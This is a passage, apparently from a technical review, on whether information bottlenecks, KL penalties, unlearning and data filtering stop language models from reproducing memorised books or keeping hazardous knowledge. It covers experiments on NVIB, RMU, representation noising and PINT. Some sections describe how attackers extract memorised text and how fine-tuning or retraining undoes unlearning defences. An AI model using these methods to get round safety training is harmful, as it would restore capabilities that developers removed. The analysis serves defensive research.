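| *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* | 65 / 52 / 48 | 33 / 31 / 13 |

They also tested Llama on the seven *Harry Potter* novels. For *The Sorcerer's Stone*, the number of extractable windows fell from 1,264 to 698 with the ordinary layer and to 163 with NVIB. The effect varied widely even within the series. The ordinary layer left 129 windows in both *The Chamber of Secrets* and *The Goblet of Fire*, but NVIB left 16 in the first and 126 in the second.

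NVIB had the lowest count for every book on both models. Across Llama's 14 books, there were 8,794 extractable windows for the base model, 4,686 with the ordinary layer and 2,145 with NVIB. Across Qwen's seven books, the totals were 975, 486 and 222. On both models, the ordinary layer removed about half of the extractable windows, and NVIB left fewer than half as many as the ordinary layer did.

El Zein and colleagues checked general ability on six benchmarks:

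| Benchmark | Llama: base / ordinary layer / NVIB | Qwen: base / ordinary layer / NVIB |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 64.0 / 60.0 / 59.8 | 49.7 / 48.2 / 49.5 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected MMLU questions) | 25.8 / 36.7 / 28.2 | 75.9 / 76.3 / 76.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 36.2 / 32.3 / 32.3 | 63.6 / 62.2 / 62.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 29.8 / 33.8 / 27.3 | 27.3 / 24.7 / 28.8 |
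| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 36.9 / 39.6 / 40.2 | 40.9 / 40.1 / 42.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 15.5 / 25.2 / 25.2 | 90.6 / 89.3 / 90.3 |

Qwen with NVIB stayed within two points of the base model on every benchmark. Llama with NVIB lost about four points on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, but it lost about as much with the ordinary layer, so the bottleneck probably did not cause the loss. Llama gained nearly ten points on IFEval with either layer, most likely from training on examples that follow instructions.

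Some of these scores are poor evidence of knowledge. MMLU-Redux consists of corrected MMLU questions, so a model should do about equally well on both. Yet the base Llama model scored 64.0 on MMLU and 25.8 on MMLU-Redux, which is close to guessing among four options, while Qwen did 26 points better on MMLU-Redux. The format of the questions and answers probably explains much of these differences. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so Qwen's gain of 1.5 points is only three more correct answers.

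NVIB slowed generation by 9.7% on Llama, from 14.30 to 15.68 milliseconds per token, and by 9.0% on Qwen, from 20.30 to 22.12. Training took 7.58 hours for Llama and 8.42 for Qwen, each a little over an hour longer than with the ordinary layer. These overheads are small compared with retraining a model.

### How much the bottleneck itself contributes

The ordinary layer has no KL penalty or noise, yet it accounts for 62% of the total fall in extractable windows on Llama and 65% on Qwen. El Zein and colleagues suggest that this layer disrupts memorised continuations by changing the vectors that reach the frozen output layer. They attribute NVIB's further reduction to compression, which they think suppresses the fine detail that recitation relies on.

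That explanation is plausible, but the NVIB block also uses a different form of attention from the ordinary layer, is trained with random noise and has 15% to 17% more parameters. It may also lack the skip connection that carries vectors past an ordinary transformer layer.

El Zein and colleagues do not specify whether their new block has a skip connection. If it does, some of the uncompressed detail still reaches the output layer. *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck* (El Zein and Henderson, 2026) describes an earlier NVIB system for protecting the text a model is processing. Removing the skip connection was essential in that system because the original vectors would otherwise have leaked past the noise. Without a skip connection, the new block has to rebuild the vectors that the output layer expects, whereas an ordinary layer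 can pass them on almost unchanged. This rebuilding alone could disrupt memorised text, even without a KL penalty.

The starting point of training may also matter. Fehr and Henderson reproduce the original model with a setting of +10 for the pseudo-counts, which determine how much weight each position gets. El Zein and colleagues use −10 for what appears to be the same setting. If so, the block starts with nearly all its weight on the component that carries no information about the text, and learns to let through only what helps with reasoning examples. Some detail specific to novels might never get through, whatever the strength of the penalties.

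The most useful missing control is therefore the same block with both KL weights set to zero. If extraction fell just as much, the penalties would not be responsible. Runs with increasing penalties would also help, because extraction should fall steadily as compression increases. El Zein and colleagues report only one penalty strength and acknowledge that the effect may depend on it. They also report a single count for each model and book, so it is unclear how much retraining the layers would change the results. Repeated runs would show whether the difference between *The Chamber of Secrets* and *The Goblet of Fire* is real.

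El Zein and Henderson's earlier study did include simpler kinds of noise. They added NVIB to BERT, an older text encoder, and measured privacy by Rényi divergence, a relative of KL divergence that gives more weight to the worst outcomes. A high value means that someone who sees the noisy vectors can tell more easily which of two texts produced them. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the worst-case divergence and the accuracy were as follows:

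| Method | Accuracy | Worst-case divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian noise on a single vector | 82.4% | 2.98 |
| Learned Gaussian noise on a single vector | 82.2% | 2.14 |
| Separate bottleneck for each token | 81.1% | 1.20 |
| NVIB | 83.0% | 0.34 |

In the earlier study, NVIB hid the input text better than simpler noise did at similar accuracy. This makes it more plausible that NVIB's penalties contribute something in the new experiment, but the earlier study tested what Z reveals about the current input, not memorisation of training data.

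It also left the noise on after training, whereas El Zein and colleagues switch it off. Switching it off removes the limit on I(Z;X), so any reduction in extraction from their model must come from what the block learned while the noise was on. Testing the same block with the noise left on would show whether the noise itself makes recitation harder.

Even with noise, the KL penalties may not compress much. In *Nonparametric Variational Differential Privacy via Embedding Parameter Clipping*, El Zein, Kumar and Henderson (2026) found that NVIB's means, variances and pseudo-counts can drift during training to values that reveal a lot about the input. Hard limits on all three cut the worst-case divergence on MRPC from 0.34 to 0.013, while accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.6%. For the extraction experiment, they report neither such limits nor a measurement of how much information the bottleneck lets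 through. Without that measurement, it is hard to tell whether the block is a narrow bottleneck, and even a narrow one can pass on the identity of the next memorised token.

### Short continuations and a sharp cutoff

The length of the text to be recovered greatly affects what the counts mean. Cooper and colleagues use prompts of 50 tokens and continuations of 50. El Zein and colleagues give prompts of 60 tokens and continuations of 40 as an example, but judging by their appendix, the main counts use prompts of 80 and continuations of only 20. When they vary the lengths for two of the books, the counts at 80 and 20 match those they report elsewhere.

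A 50-token continuation reaches a p_z of 0.001 if its tokens have a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 87%. For a 20-token continuation, about 71% is enough. If the typical probability in a 20-token continuation is 75%, p_z is 0.75²⁰, or 0.0032, and the window counts as extractable. At 70%, p_z is 0.0008 and the window doesn't count.

The text in that window has become harder to extract, but extraction is still possible. By Hayes and colleagues' formula for repeated attempts, an attacker who samples 1,000 continuations would have a 96% chance of recovering it before the change and a 55% chance afterwards. Cooper and colleagues add that later work can often recover nearly verbatim text in a single deterministic attempt when p_z is close to the cutoff.

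A fall from 75% to 70% could also occur without the model losing anything specific to the book. It corresponds to an increase in loss of 0.07 nats per token, or about 7% in perplexity. Both added layers were trained only on reasoning examples, so the models may have become slightly worse at predicting fiction in general. The six benchmarks would not reveal this, because none of them measures how well the models predict ordinary prose.

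A novel published after the model's training cutoff would be a good comparison. If the layers lowered token probabilities as much in that novel as in *Animal Farm*, the effect would be general, whereas a drop only in *Animal Farm* would mean the bottleneck was filtering memorised text as intended. Cooper and colleagues used four books from 2025 in this way to check their own test on Llama models.

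The cutoff does not explain the whole effect, which also appears in the average p_z over all windows. For *Animal Farm* on Llama, the average fell from 0.0105 to 0.0029 with the ordinary layer and 0.0005 with NVIB. For *The Sorcerer's Stone*, it was 25 times lower with NVIB than with the ordinary layer, and for *The Chamber of Secrets*, 74 times lower. If a general loss of skill caused these last two differences, perplexity on fiction would have to be roughly 18% and 24% higher with NVIB than with the ordinary layer. That would be considerable damage, and I think some selective effect on memorised text is more likely. For *Crime and Punishment*, however, the average was only 1.8 times lower, which a 3% increase in perplexity could explain.

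Some of the extractable windows may never have been memorised, since shorter continuations are easier to guess. Cooper and colleagues' controls all used 50-token continuations. In one novel from 2025, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most probable of about 62,000 continuations had a p_z of around 10⁻¹⁶. At the same typical probability per token, a 20-token continuation would have a p_z of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, still far below the cutoff. Short passages vary more in predictability, so a few predictable phrases may exceed the cutoff, but most of the windows extracted from the base models probably contain memorised text.

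The windows also overlap, since they start every 10 tokens and each continuation is 20 tokens long, so almost every token falls into two continuations. A memorised passage of 200 tokens therefore counts 19 times, while one of 20 tokens counts at most once. The 1,506 windows for *Animal Farm* cover between about 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. The overlap doesn't favour either layer, but it makes small differences unreliable, such as 8 windows against 7 for *The Two Towers* on Qwen. Cooper and colleagues avoid double counting by reporting the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one extractable continuation.

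El Zein and colleagues tested longer continuations on Llama with *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*:

| Prompt and continuation | Base | Ordinary layer | NVIB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 tokens | 320 | 187 | 163 |
| 60 and 40 tokens | 65 | 22 | 18 |
| 50 and 50 tokens | 15 | 2 | 1 |

At the standard length of 50 tokens, the ordinary layer accounts for 13 of the 14 windows that NVIB removes. One book with so few extractable windows is too little evidence to draw a conclusion. A test at this length on *Animal Farm* or *The Sorcerer's Stone* would be much more informative.

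### Text that remains in the frozen model

El Zein and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment shows memorised data became harder to extract, not that it was removed. Anyone with the model file can take out the added block. The method could therefore help a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but it offers no protection if the weights are public, as they are for Llama and Qwen.

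An attacker without access to the weights might also do better with longer prompts. Cooper and colleagues tried prompts of up to 800 tokens and found that longer ones usually brought more memorised text above the cutoff, whereas El Zein and colleagues used at most 80 tokens. NVIB may hide the details that identify a passage when the prompt is short, but a prompt of several pages contains many more such details.

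The distinction between suppression and removal also matters for copyright. Cooper and colleagues separate two legal questions, whether a model's outputs are infringing copies and whether the model itself is one. They argue that a model with a memorised book in its weights may count as a copy even if no one can practically extract the book. A successful bottleneck would reduce the risk from the outputs but leave open whether the model itself is an infringing copy.

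### A bottleneck in code fine-tuning

El Zein and colleagues' study appears to be the only one from 2025 or 2026 that tests how an information bottleneck affects extraction from a language model. The closest alternative is *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method for fine-tuning models to write code. In this method, the bottleneck acts while the weights are changing, so it could in principle affect what they store.

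Wang and colleagues observe that fine-tuned code models are inconsistent and may solve a problem in only one of ten attempts. They attribute this to a "memorization barrier", in which the base model has already memorised much of the fine-tuning data, so training begins at a poor solution and has difficulty leaving it.

The experiments measure memorisation with Min-K% Prob, the average loss over the least likely 20% of tokens in a text. A low score means that the model assigns fairly high probability even to these tokens. On two sets of code examples, the base models' scores overlapped substantially with those of the fine-tuned models. Scores on TOFU, a set of texts about invented authors that the base models cannot have seen, indicated much weaker memorisation.

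However, code may be easier to predict than the biography of an invented person. Keywords, brackets and repeated variable names are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen the program. A better comparison would use new code in the same programming language.

Wang and colleagues also removed the 10% of fine-tuning examples with the lowest scores, the most "memorised" ones, and DeepSeek-Coder 7B then solved substantially more problems on the first attempt. This fits the idea of a barrier, but those examples are also the most predictable, and a model may have little to learn from them for that reason alone. Removing a random 10% would have shown whether the choice of examples mattered. The best share to remove varied from about 10% for DeepSeek-Coder to 20% for CodeLlama 7B, so Wang and colleagues looked for a method that keeps all the data.

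Their method attaches a variational information bottleneck (VIB) to an intermediate layer, such as layer 20. An encoder turns the hidden vectors h(x) for a problem description x into a noisy representation Z, and fine-tuning minimises

$$L_{\text{FT}} + \alpha\Big(\mathrm{KL}(q(z|h(x))\,\|\,p(z)) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y|z)\right]\Big)$$

where L_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, y is the correct program and p(z) is a fixed prior. For OriGen, a set of about 222,000 examples in the hardware language Verilog, they set α to 0.1 and β to 0.02.

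As written, this formula need not compress the model at all. It puts β on the prediction term, so a value of 0.02 is equivalent to a weight of 50 on the KL term in the convention used for the theory above. In that convention, any weight of 1 or more makes it optimal for Z to carry no information, which the encoder can achieve by ignoring h(x). The ordinary loss does not depend on Z, so the rest of the model could still use every detail in its hidden vectors. The method clearly changed the models, but the formula does not explain how, though the training code may scale the terms differently.

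The gains in reliability were large. The table shows the percentage of Verilog problems that DeepSeek-Coder solved.

| Problems and measure | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, one attempt | 34.6 | 42.6 | 52.0 |
| Human-written, at least one of ten correct | 44.2 | 57.8 | 55.8 |
| Human-written, all ten correct | 24.4 | 27.6 | 48.1 |
| Machine-written, one attempt | 56.5 | 67.8 | 75.7 |
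| Machine-written, at least one of ten correct | 67.1 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| Machine-written, all ten correct | 43.7 | 49.7 | 69.2 |

CodeLlama's first-attempt score rose by about four points on both sets. Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on examples in several programming languages, improved from 56.7% to 61.6% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems.

Some of the other numbers contain errors. For CodeLlama, the reported share of human-written problems with at least one correct answer is lower for ten attempts than for five, which is impossible. DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval scores after ordinary fine-tuning also look wrong. A score of 32.05% would be 52.6 of HumanEval's 164 problems, but it matches 50 out of 156, the number of human-written Verilog problems. That row may come from the wrong benchmark, so the comparison based on it is unreliable.

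Despite the name of the method, Wang and colleagues did not test whether it reduces memorisation. They reported Min-K% scores for the base models and after ordinary fine-tuning, but not after fine-tuning with the bottleneck. They also compared the hidden vectors of the most and least "memorised" examples at layer 20. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the two groups further apart, while the bottleneck reduced the distance and the angle between them by more than half. The model therefore represents the two groups more similarly with the bottleneck, but it might still reproduce examples from both.

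The gains could even come with easier extraction of memorised programs. On the human-written problems, the bottleneck nearly doubled the share that DeepSeek-Coder solved in all ten attempts, yet slightly lowered the share it solved at least once. The model seems to have become more consistent without solving a wider range of problems. A model that concentrates its probability on fewer answers is more likely to repeat the same one, and if that answer is a memorised program, p_z rises.

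## Experiments on removing hazardous knowledge

The tests on canaries, TinyMem and added bottlenecks all measured whether a model reproduces particular strings. They show little about whether a penalty on information also removes knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. No published experiment appears to train a language model with an ordinary information bottleneck, or with a KL penalty on its weights, and then test its knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. The closest experiments use objectives that single out examples of the unwanted text.

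Theory suggests that an ordinary bottleneck would not remove hazardous knowledge. It keeps whatever helps to predict the next token, and knowledge of virology, like knowledge of grammar, helps to predict virology papers.

A KL penalty on the weights would remove one-off details more readily than content that recurs. If a hazardous technique takes 1,000 nats to store and lowers the loss by 1 nat in each of 5,000 passages, the penalty's coefficient β would have to exceed 5 to remove it. A penalty that strong would also remove all the harmless knowledge that lowers the loss by less than 5 nats per nat of storage.

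A bottleneck trained only on harmless text might lose some specialist knowledge, because that text doesn't require it. El Zein and colleagues trained their bottleneck on reasoning examples but tested it on recitation of novels. The models kept most of their general knowledge.

### Collapsing the representations of unwanted text

Methods that target particular knowledge usually use a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains text on which it should stay the same. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) set the standard test for hazardous knowledge. A method succeeds if the model's accuracy on the WMDP questions falls towards chance (25%) while its general abilities remain. The method may not train on the questions, because the aim is to remove a whole area of knowledge from limited samples. The WMDP team tried to remove biology and cybersecurity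 knowledge but not chemistry, where they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which came out with the benchmark, moves all representations of the forget set towards one random point. Its forget loss is

$$\frac{1}{md}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|z_j - cu\|^2$$

where z_j is the representation at one of m positions in the text, d is its number of dimensions, u is a random direction and c sets the distance of the target from zero. A second term keeps representations of the retain set close to their original values. If the forget loss reaches zero, every position has the same representation, and Z carries no information about the unwanted text. RMU is therefore an extreme bottleneck that applies only to selected text.

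WMDP scores are an imperfect measure of success. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46% on the biology questions. The benchmark's forget set also covers the questions unevenly. *SHRED* (2026) found keywords from the correct answers in the forget set for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A method could therefore remove everything in the forget set and still leave the model able to answer many questions.

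### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, came closer to a variational bottleneck. They wanted to protect models whose weights an attacker can download and fine-tune. Their loss has three terms:

$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless text. The ascent term is the loss on harmful responses, and its minus sign means that training increases it. The noise term is

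$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \mathrm{KL}(p(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I))$$

where x is harmful text and N(0,I) is Gaussian noise. This is the penalty in a variational information bottleneck (VIB), but it applies only to harmful text. Rosati and colleagues argue that reducing I(Z;X) in this way makes it less likely that fine-tuning will restore the harmful behaviour. Their proof relies on a simplified model of training that leaves out its randomness.

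The implementation replaces the KL divergence with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares a sample of harmful representations with a sample of noise. This condition is weaker because the average KL penalty has two parts, I(Z;X) and the mismatch with the prior, and comparing the two samples measures only the mismatch. The representations could look like noise as a group while each one still identified its input, so the method as implemented doesn't guarantee a low I(Z;X).

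It still worked well in the main experiments. Rosati and colleagues applied it to Llama 2 7B Chat, then fine-tuned the model on harmful questions and answers. A classifier scored the harmfulness of its responses:

| Defence | Before attack | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| More safety training | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Stability and ascent terms only | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
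| All three terms | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The noise term provided most of the protection, as the comparison without it shows. General ability barely changed, with MMLU falling from 46% to 45%, and the model could still learn harmless tasks. The defence also held for types of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of the defence training. After the strongest attack, scores for these harms were between 0.00 and 0.14 with the defence and between 0.74 and 0.80 without it.

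Those types of harm came from the same dataset as the rest. A different set of harmful questions broke the defence, as did attacks with more data and better-chosen training settings. The results were also sensitive to the defender's settings. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites Qi and colleagues' broader argument that tests of lasting defences may overestimate how well they work.

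The experiments also measured whether the model would give harmful or toxic responses, not whether it knew how to make a weapon. A model can refuse to state a dangerous fact it knows, or comply with a dangerous request but get the facts wrong.

### Penalising what predicts the next token

A more recent method, PINT, measures the dependence between representations and the words they predict. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For m positions in the forget set, it is

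$$\frac{1}{m^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

K is a table of how similar each pair of representations is, L records which pairs have the same next token, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when positions with the same next token have similar representations.

For example, suppose there are four positions, two followed by "actor" and two by "lawyer". If positions followed by the same word share a representation, and the two representations are completely dissimilar, HSIC is 0.25. If all four positions share one representation, as RMU is designed to achieve, HSIC is zero. It is also zero if one "actor" position shares a representation with one "lawyer" position and the remaining two share another. PINT can therefore make representations uninformative about the next token without making them all identical.

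An ordinary bottleneck rewards information about the next token, whereas PINT penalises it on the forget set. Shkabrii and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the model predicts the next token of that text correctly:

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{accuracy by guessing} \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}}$$

C depends on how sharply the model's predictions change between nearby representations. In the experiments, C never grew enough to cancel the fall in HSIC. But the bound concerns exact next tokens in the forget set, so it does not cover a model that explains the same facts in other words. PINT also acts only on the last layer, and earlier layers could keep information that the last one loses.

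Shkabrii and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters in eight settings, including hazardous biology and cybersecurity. PINT had the best average trade-off between forgetting and general ability. That average also covers personal information, copyrighted text and planted noise, so it only partly reflects results on hazardous knowledge.

Two other methods use mutual information more directly. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) minimises a variational upper bound on the information that representations carry about the forget set, but applies it to classifiers. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) penalises only the information that the unwanted data adds to the retained data. This makes sense for a copyrighted article whose facts also appear in the retained data, but it could be a weakness for hazardous knowledge, because a technique that can be pieced together from retained textbooks would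 not be penalised.

### The KL term that protects other behaviour

The most common KL term in unlearning preserves the model's behaviour on data it should retain, and does not itself remove anything. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, trains the model to make the forget set less likely. It can raise the loss without limit, so it can ruin the model. Developers therefore add a penalty on the KL divergence between the altered and original models' predictions on the retain set. They can instead continue ordinary training on that set, but this rewards only the token that actually comes next, whereas the KL penalty preserves the original model's probabilities for every possible next token.

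The choice between the KL term and ordinary training makes some difference to the results. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) compared the two on news articles, averaging scores on six criteria, where higher is better. With gradient ascent, the average was 0.590 with the KL term and 0.561 with ordinary training. With negative preference optimisation, a more restrained way of making text less likely, the averages were 0.635 and 0.625 respectively.

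The retain set determines what the penalty protects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) uses Wikidata, a large collection of general facts, as the retain set when removing WMDP content. If a retain set contains little microbiology, the model can lose harmless microbiology knowledge with almost no increase in the penalty. If it contains hazardous material that nobody noticed, the penalty helps preserve that material. Like the penalty in reinforcement learning, this one applies only to outputs, so the model's internal representations can change freely.

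RMU and PINT instead penalise the squared distance between the old and new representations of the retain set. This is proportional to the KL divergence between two normal distributions with equal variance, centred on the old and new representations.

### Removed or only suppressed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal in terms of mutual information. If Y is the answer to a question and U(W) the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

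$$I(U(W);Y) = 0$$

For example, a model may have learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method has truly removed this fact, the model's weights should look no different from those of a model that had learned 1949 and then gone through the same unlearning.

This mutual information is too hard to compute, so Deeb and Roger test for it indirectly. They apply unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, retrain the model on some of them and test it on the rest. Since the facts are unrelated, the model cannot learn the test answers from retraining. If its accuracy on the test questions recovers, the answers must still have been in the weights.

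The experiments tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained text, and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. The facts included historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For methods that reduced the model's accuracy on other questions by no more than 5%, retraining brought accuracy on knowledge from pretraining back to at least 88% of the level that the original model reached after the same retraining.

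The 88% slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that is about 53%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the altered model has recovered 79% of the original's advantage over guessing. This is still strong evidence that the knowledge was suppressed. Accuracy often recovered even when Deeb and Roger left out the term that protects other behaviour, so that term does not explain why the information stayed in the weights.

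The results differed for made-up birthdays that the model had learned through brief fine-tuning. Gradient ascent and training on wrong answers kept recovery below 35%, but RMU did not. Tests that plant facts by fine-tuning may therefore make unlearning look better than it is.

Deeb and Roger also retrained a model protected by representation noising. After a wider search for training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Rosati and colleagues had found that a linear classifier was worse at recognising harmful text from the protected model's representations, but the weights can still contain information that such a classifier misses.

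Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how a model can suppress knowledge without losing it. The output layer multiplies the last hidden vector by a matrix to obtain a score for each token. If moving the vector in some direction changes all the scores by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same. Information stored in that direction does not affect the output. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove bounds on both sides:

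$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;\text{output}\,|\,C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu)$$

S is the sensitive content, R is the hidden vector and C is the preceding text. μ is the signal that S produces in the chosen direction, and N is the entropy power of μ, which equals its variance if μ follows a bell curve. τ² is the variance of the noise, and ε is the output layer's sensitivity to the chosen direction. If μ follows a bell curve with variance 3 and the noise has variance 1, the hidden vector carries at least 1 bit about S. With ε = 0.01, the output reveals at most 0.0003 nats.

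Experiments suggest that this happens in practice, as the theorem shows it can. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer on the hidden vectors of each layer, using part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. They recovered substantial information after several unlearning methods, including on WMDP. In one example, a model gave 2004 as the year of an event in a news article, but the new output layer recovered the correct year, 2005, from an earlier layer. RMU had appeared robust in tests with simple classifiers, but much more information was recovered when the new layer could generate whole answers.

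The paper's own method, PARS, trains the model against such output layers at several depths. After relearning on news articles, verbatim recall was 61% lower with PARS than with an earlier method designed to resist relearning, but recall of facts, which is the better guide to hazardous knowledge, was only 19% lower.

Retraining can also raise accuracy on hazardous questions by repairing general damage to the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that scored only 26.3% on general questions after gradient ascent damaged it. Retraining raised its accuracy on hazardous questions by 16.5 points, but also raised its general accuracy to 54.5%, so much of the apparent recovery probably came from this repair. Deeb and Roger limited how much accuracy their models could lose, which makes this explanation unlikely for their main results.

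### Keeping the material out of pretraining

Filtering training data can keep a model from learning hazardous information and later reproducing it. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strongest filter searched for terms common in such documents and removed 8.42% of the documents from the main training stage and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A more selective version also used a small classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

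The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. When O'Brien and colleagues scored each possible answer separately instead of showing all the options, the filtered models' accuracy on biothreat questions was at chance. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to process harmful text differently.

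O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, though they think an attacker would struggle to get good training data. Their models were also weak by current standards. They stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and tested only on substitutes for truly dangerous knowledge.

Filtering the training data limits what a model's weights store, but the model can still represent information given in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, filtered models could use it. Models with circuit breaking had difficulty doing so, because that method interferes with the model's representations. Combining the two methods gave better protection, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with a supplied document.

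Filters can also remove single words or phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. They found that removing words or phrases did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and for the largest ones it slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computation.

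*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with a penalty that suppresses medical knowledge during pretraining. Without filtering, the ordinary training objective rewards learning the medical text while the penalty discourages it, and a larger model may have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives and keep the knowledge. The experiments used models of up to about 1 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the combination would work for hazardous knowledge in larger models.

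### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering works badly when harmful material is mislabelled. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and delete it after training. Their method resembles memorisation sinks, but it confines a subject instead of individual passages:

1. Text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved parameters.
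2. Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest learns to work without them.
3. Unlabelled text updates everything. Unwanted text that the labels missed still mostly changes the reserved part, because that part already handles the subject.

Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than 1 million Spanish tokens. The share of Spanish knowledge that leaked into the rest of the network fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

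They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. To test durability, they retrained it on biology until its loss matched that of an unfiltered model. This took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained without biology and related subjects. After RMU, it took 13 million. The filtered model is a useful baseline because any model can learn a subject with enough training. The method required about 5% more computation, and the models were too small for meaningful WMDP scores.

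*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could give a trusted laboratory the virology module and leave it out of the public version. The experiments used models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the test with these four subjects used a model with 800 million.

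## Observations of released models, and why the effects weaken with scale

Researchers have tried most of the methods above on models much smaller than those in public use. Released models provide evidence at full size, but only about ordinary training. Developers normally pretrain them with weight decay and choose the settings that give the best predictions on held-out text. These models still reproduce long passages of their training data, so weight decay and this choice of settings are not enough to prevent memorisation.

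### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues looked for such passages in 14 open-weight models, using 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. They drew 100 at random and picked the other 100 by hand, including famous works, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. They tested models that continue a text, not chatbots, so the results provide little evidence about the KL penalties used in later training.

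The table shows the percentage of each book's characters that fell within at least one extractable 50-token continuation, with the usual cutoff of one success in a thousand attempts.

| Book | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4 | 2.6 | 34.8 | 36.4 | 96.3 | 58.2 | 1.7 |
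| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 1.9 | 16.2 | 67.3 | 71.2 | 81.2 | 30.6 | 5.1 |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.9 | 56.9 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 84.2 | 27.3 | 5.6 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 0.7 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 39.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| *Beloved* | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| *Americanah* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

For most of the 200 books, as for *Americanah*, less than 2% of the text is extractable even from Llama 3.1 70B. Across random passages from Books3, that model's extraction rate is about 0.6%. Yet it has memorised essentially all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The figure in the table is lower because the file also contains a foreword and an appendix that the model has not memorised.

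Larger models usually memorise more, but size is not the only factor. Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B are almost the same size and come from the same company, but the later one memorised nearly three times as much of the first *Harry Potter* novel. A smaller model can even memorise more than a larger one. Pythia 12B would reproduce 0.26% of the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* at least half the time, compared with 0.12% for Llama 3.1 70B.

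Copies of a passage outside the book also affect whether a model memorises it. Phi 4's developers report that they did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it still reproduced four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two regions of *Beloved*, which contain famous lines that appear on many websites.

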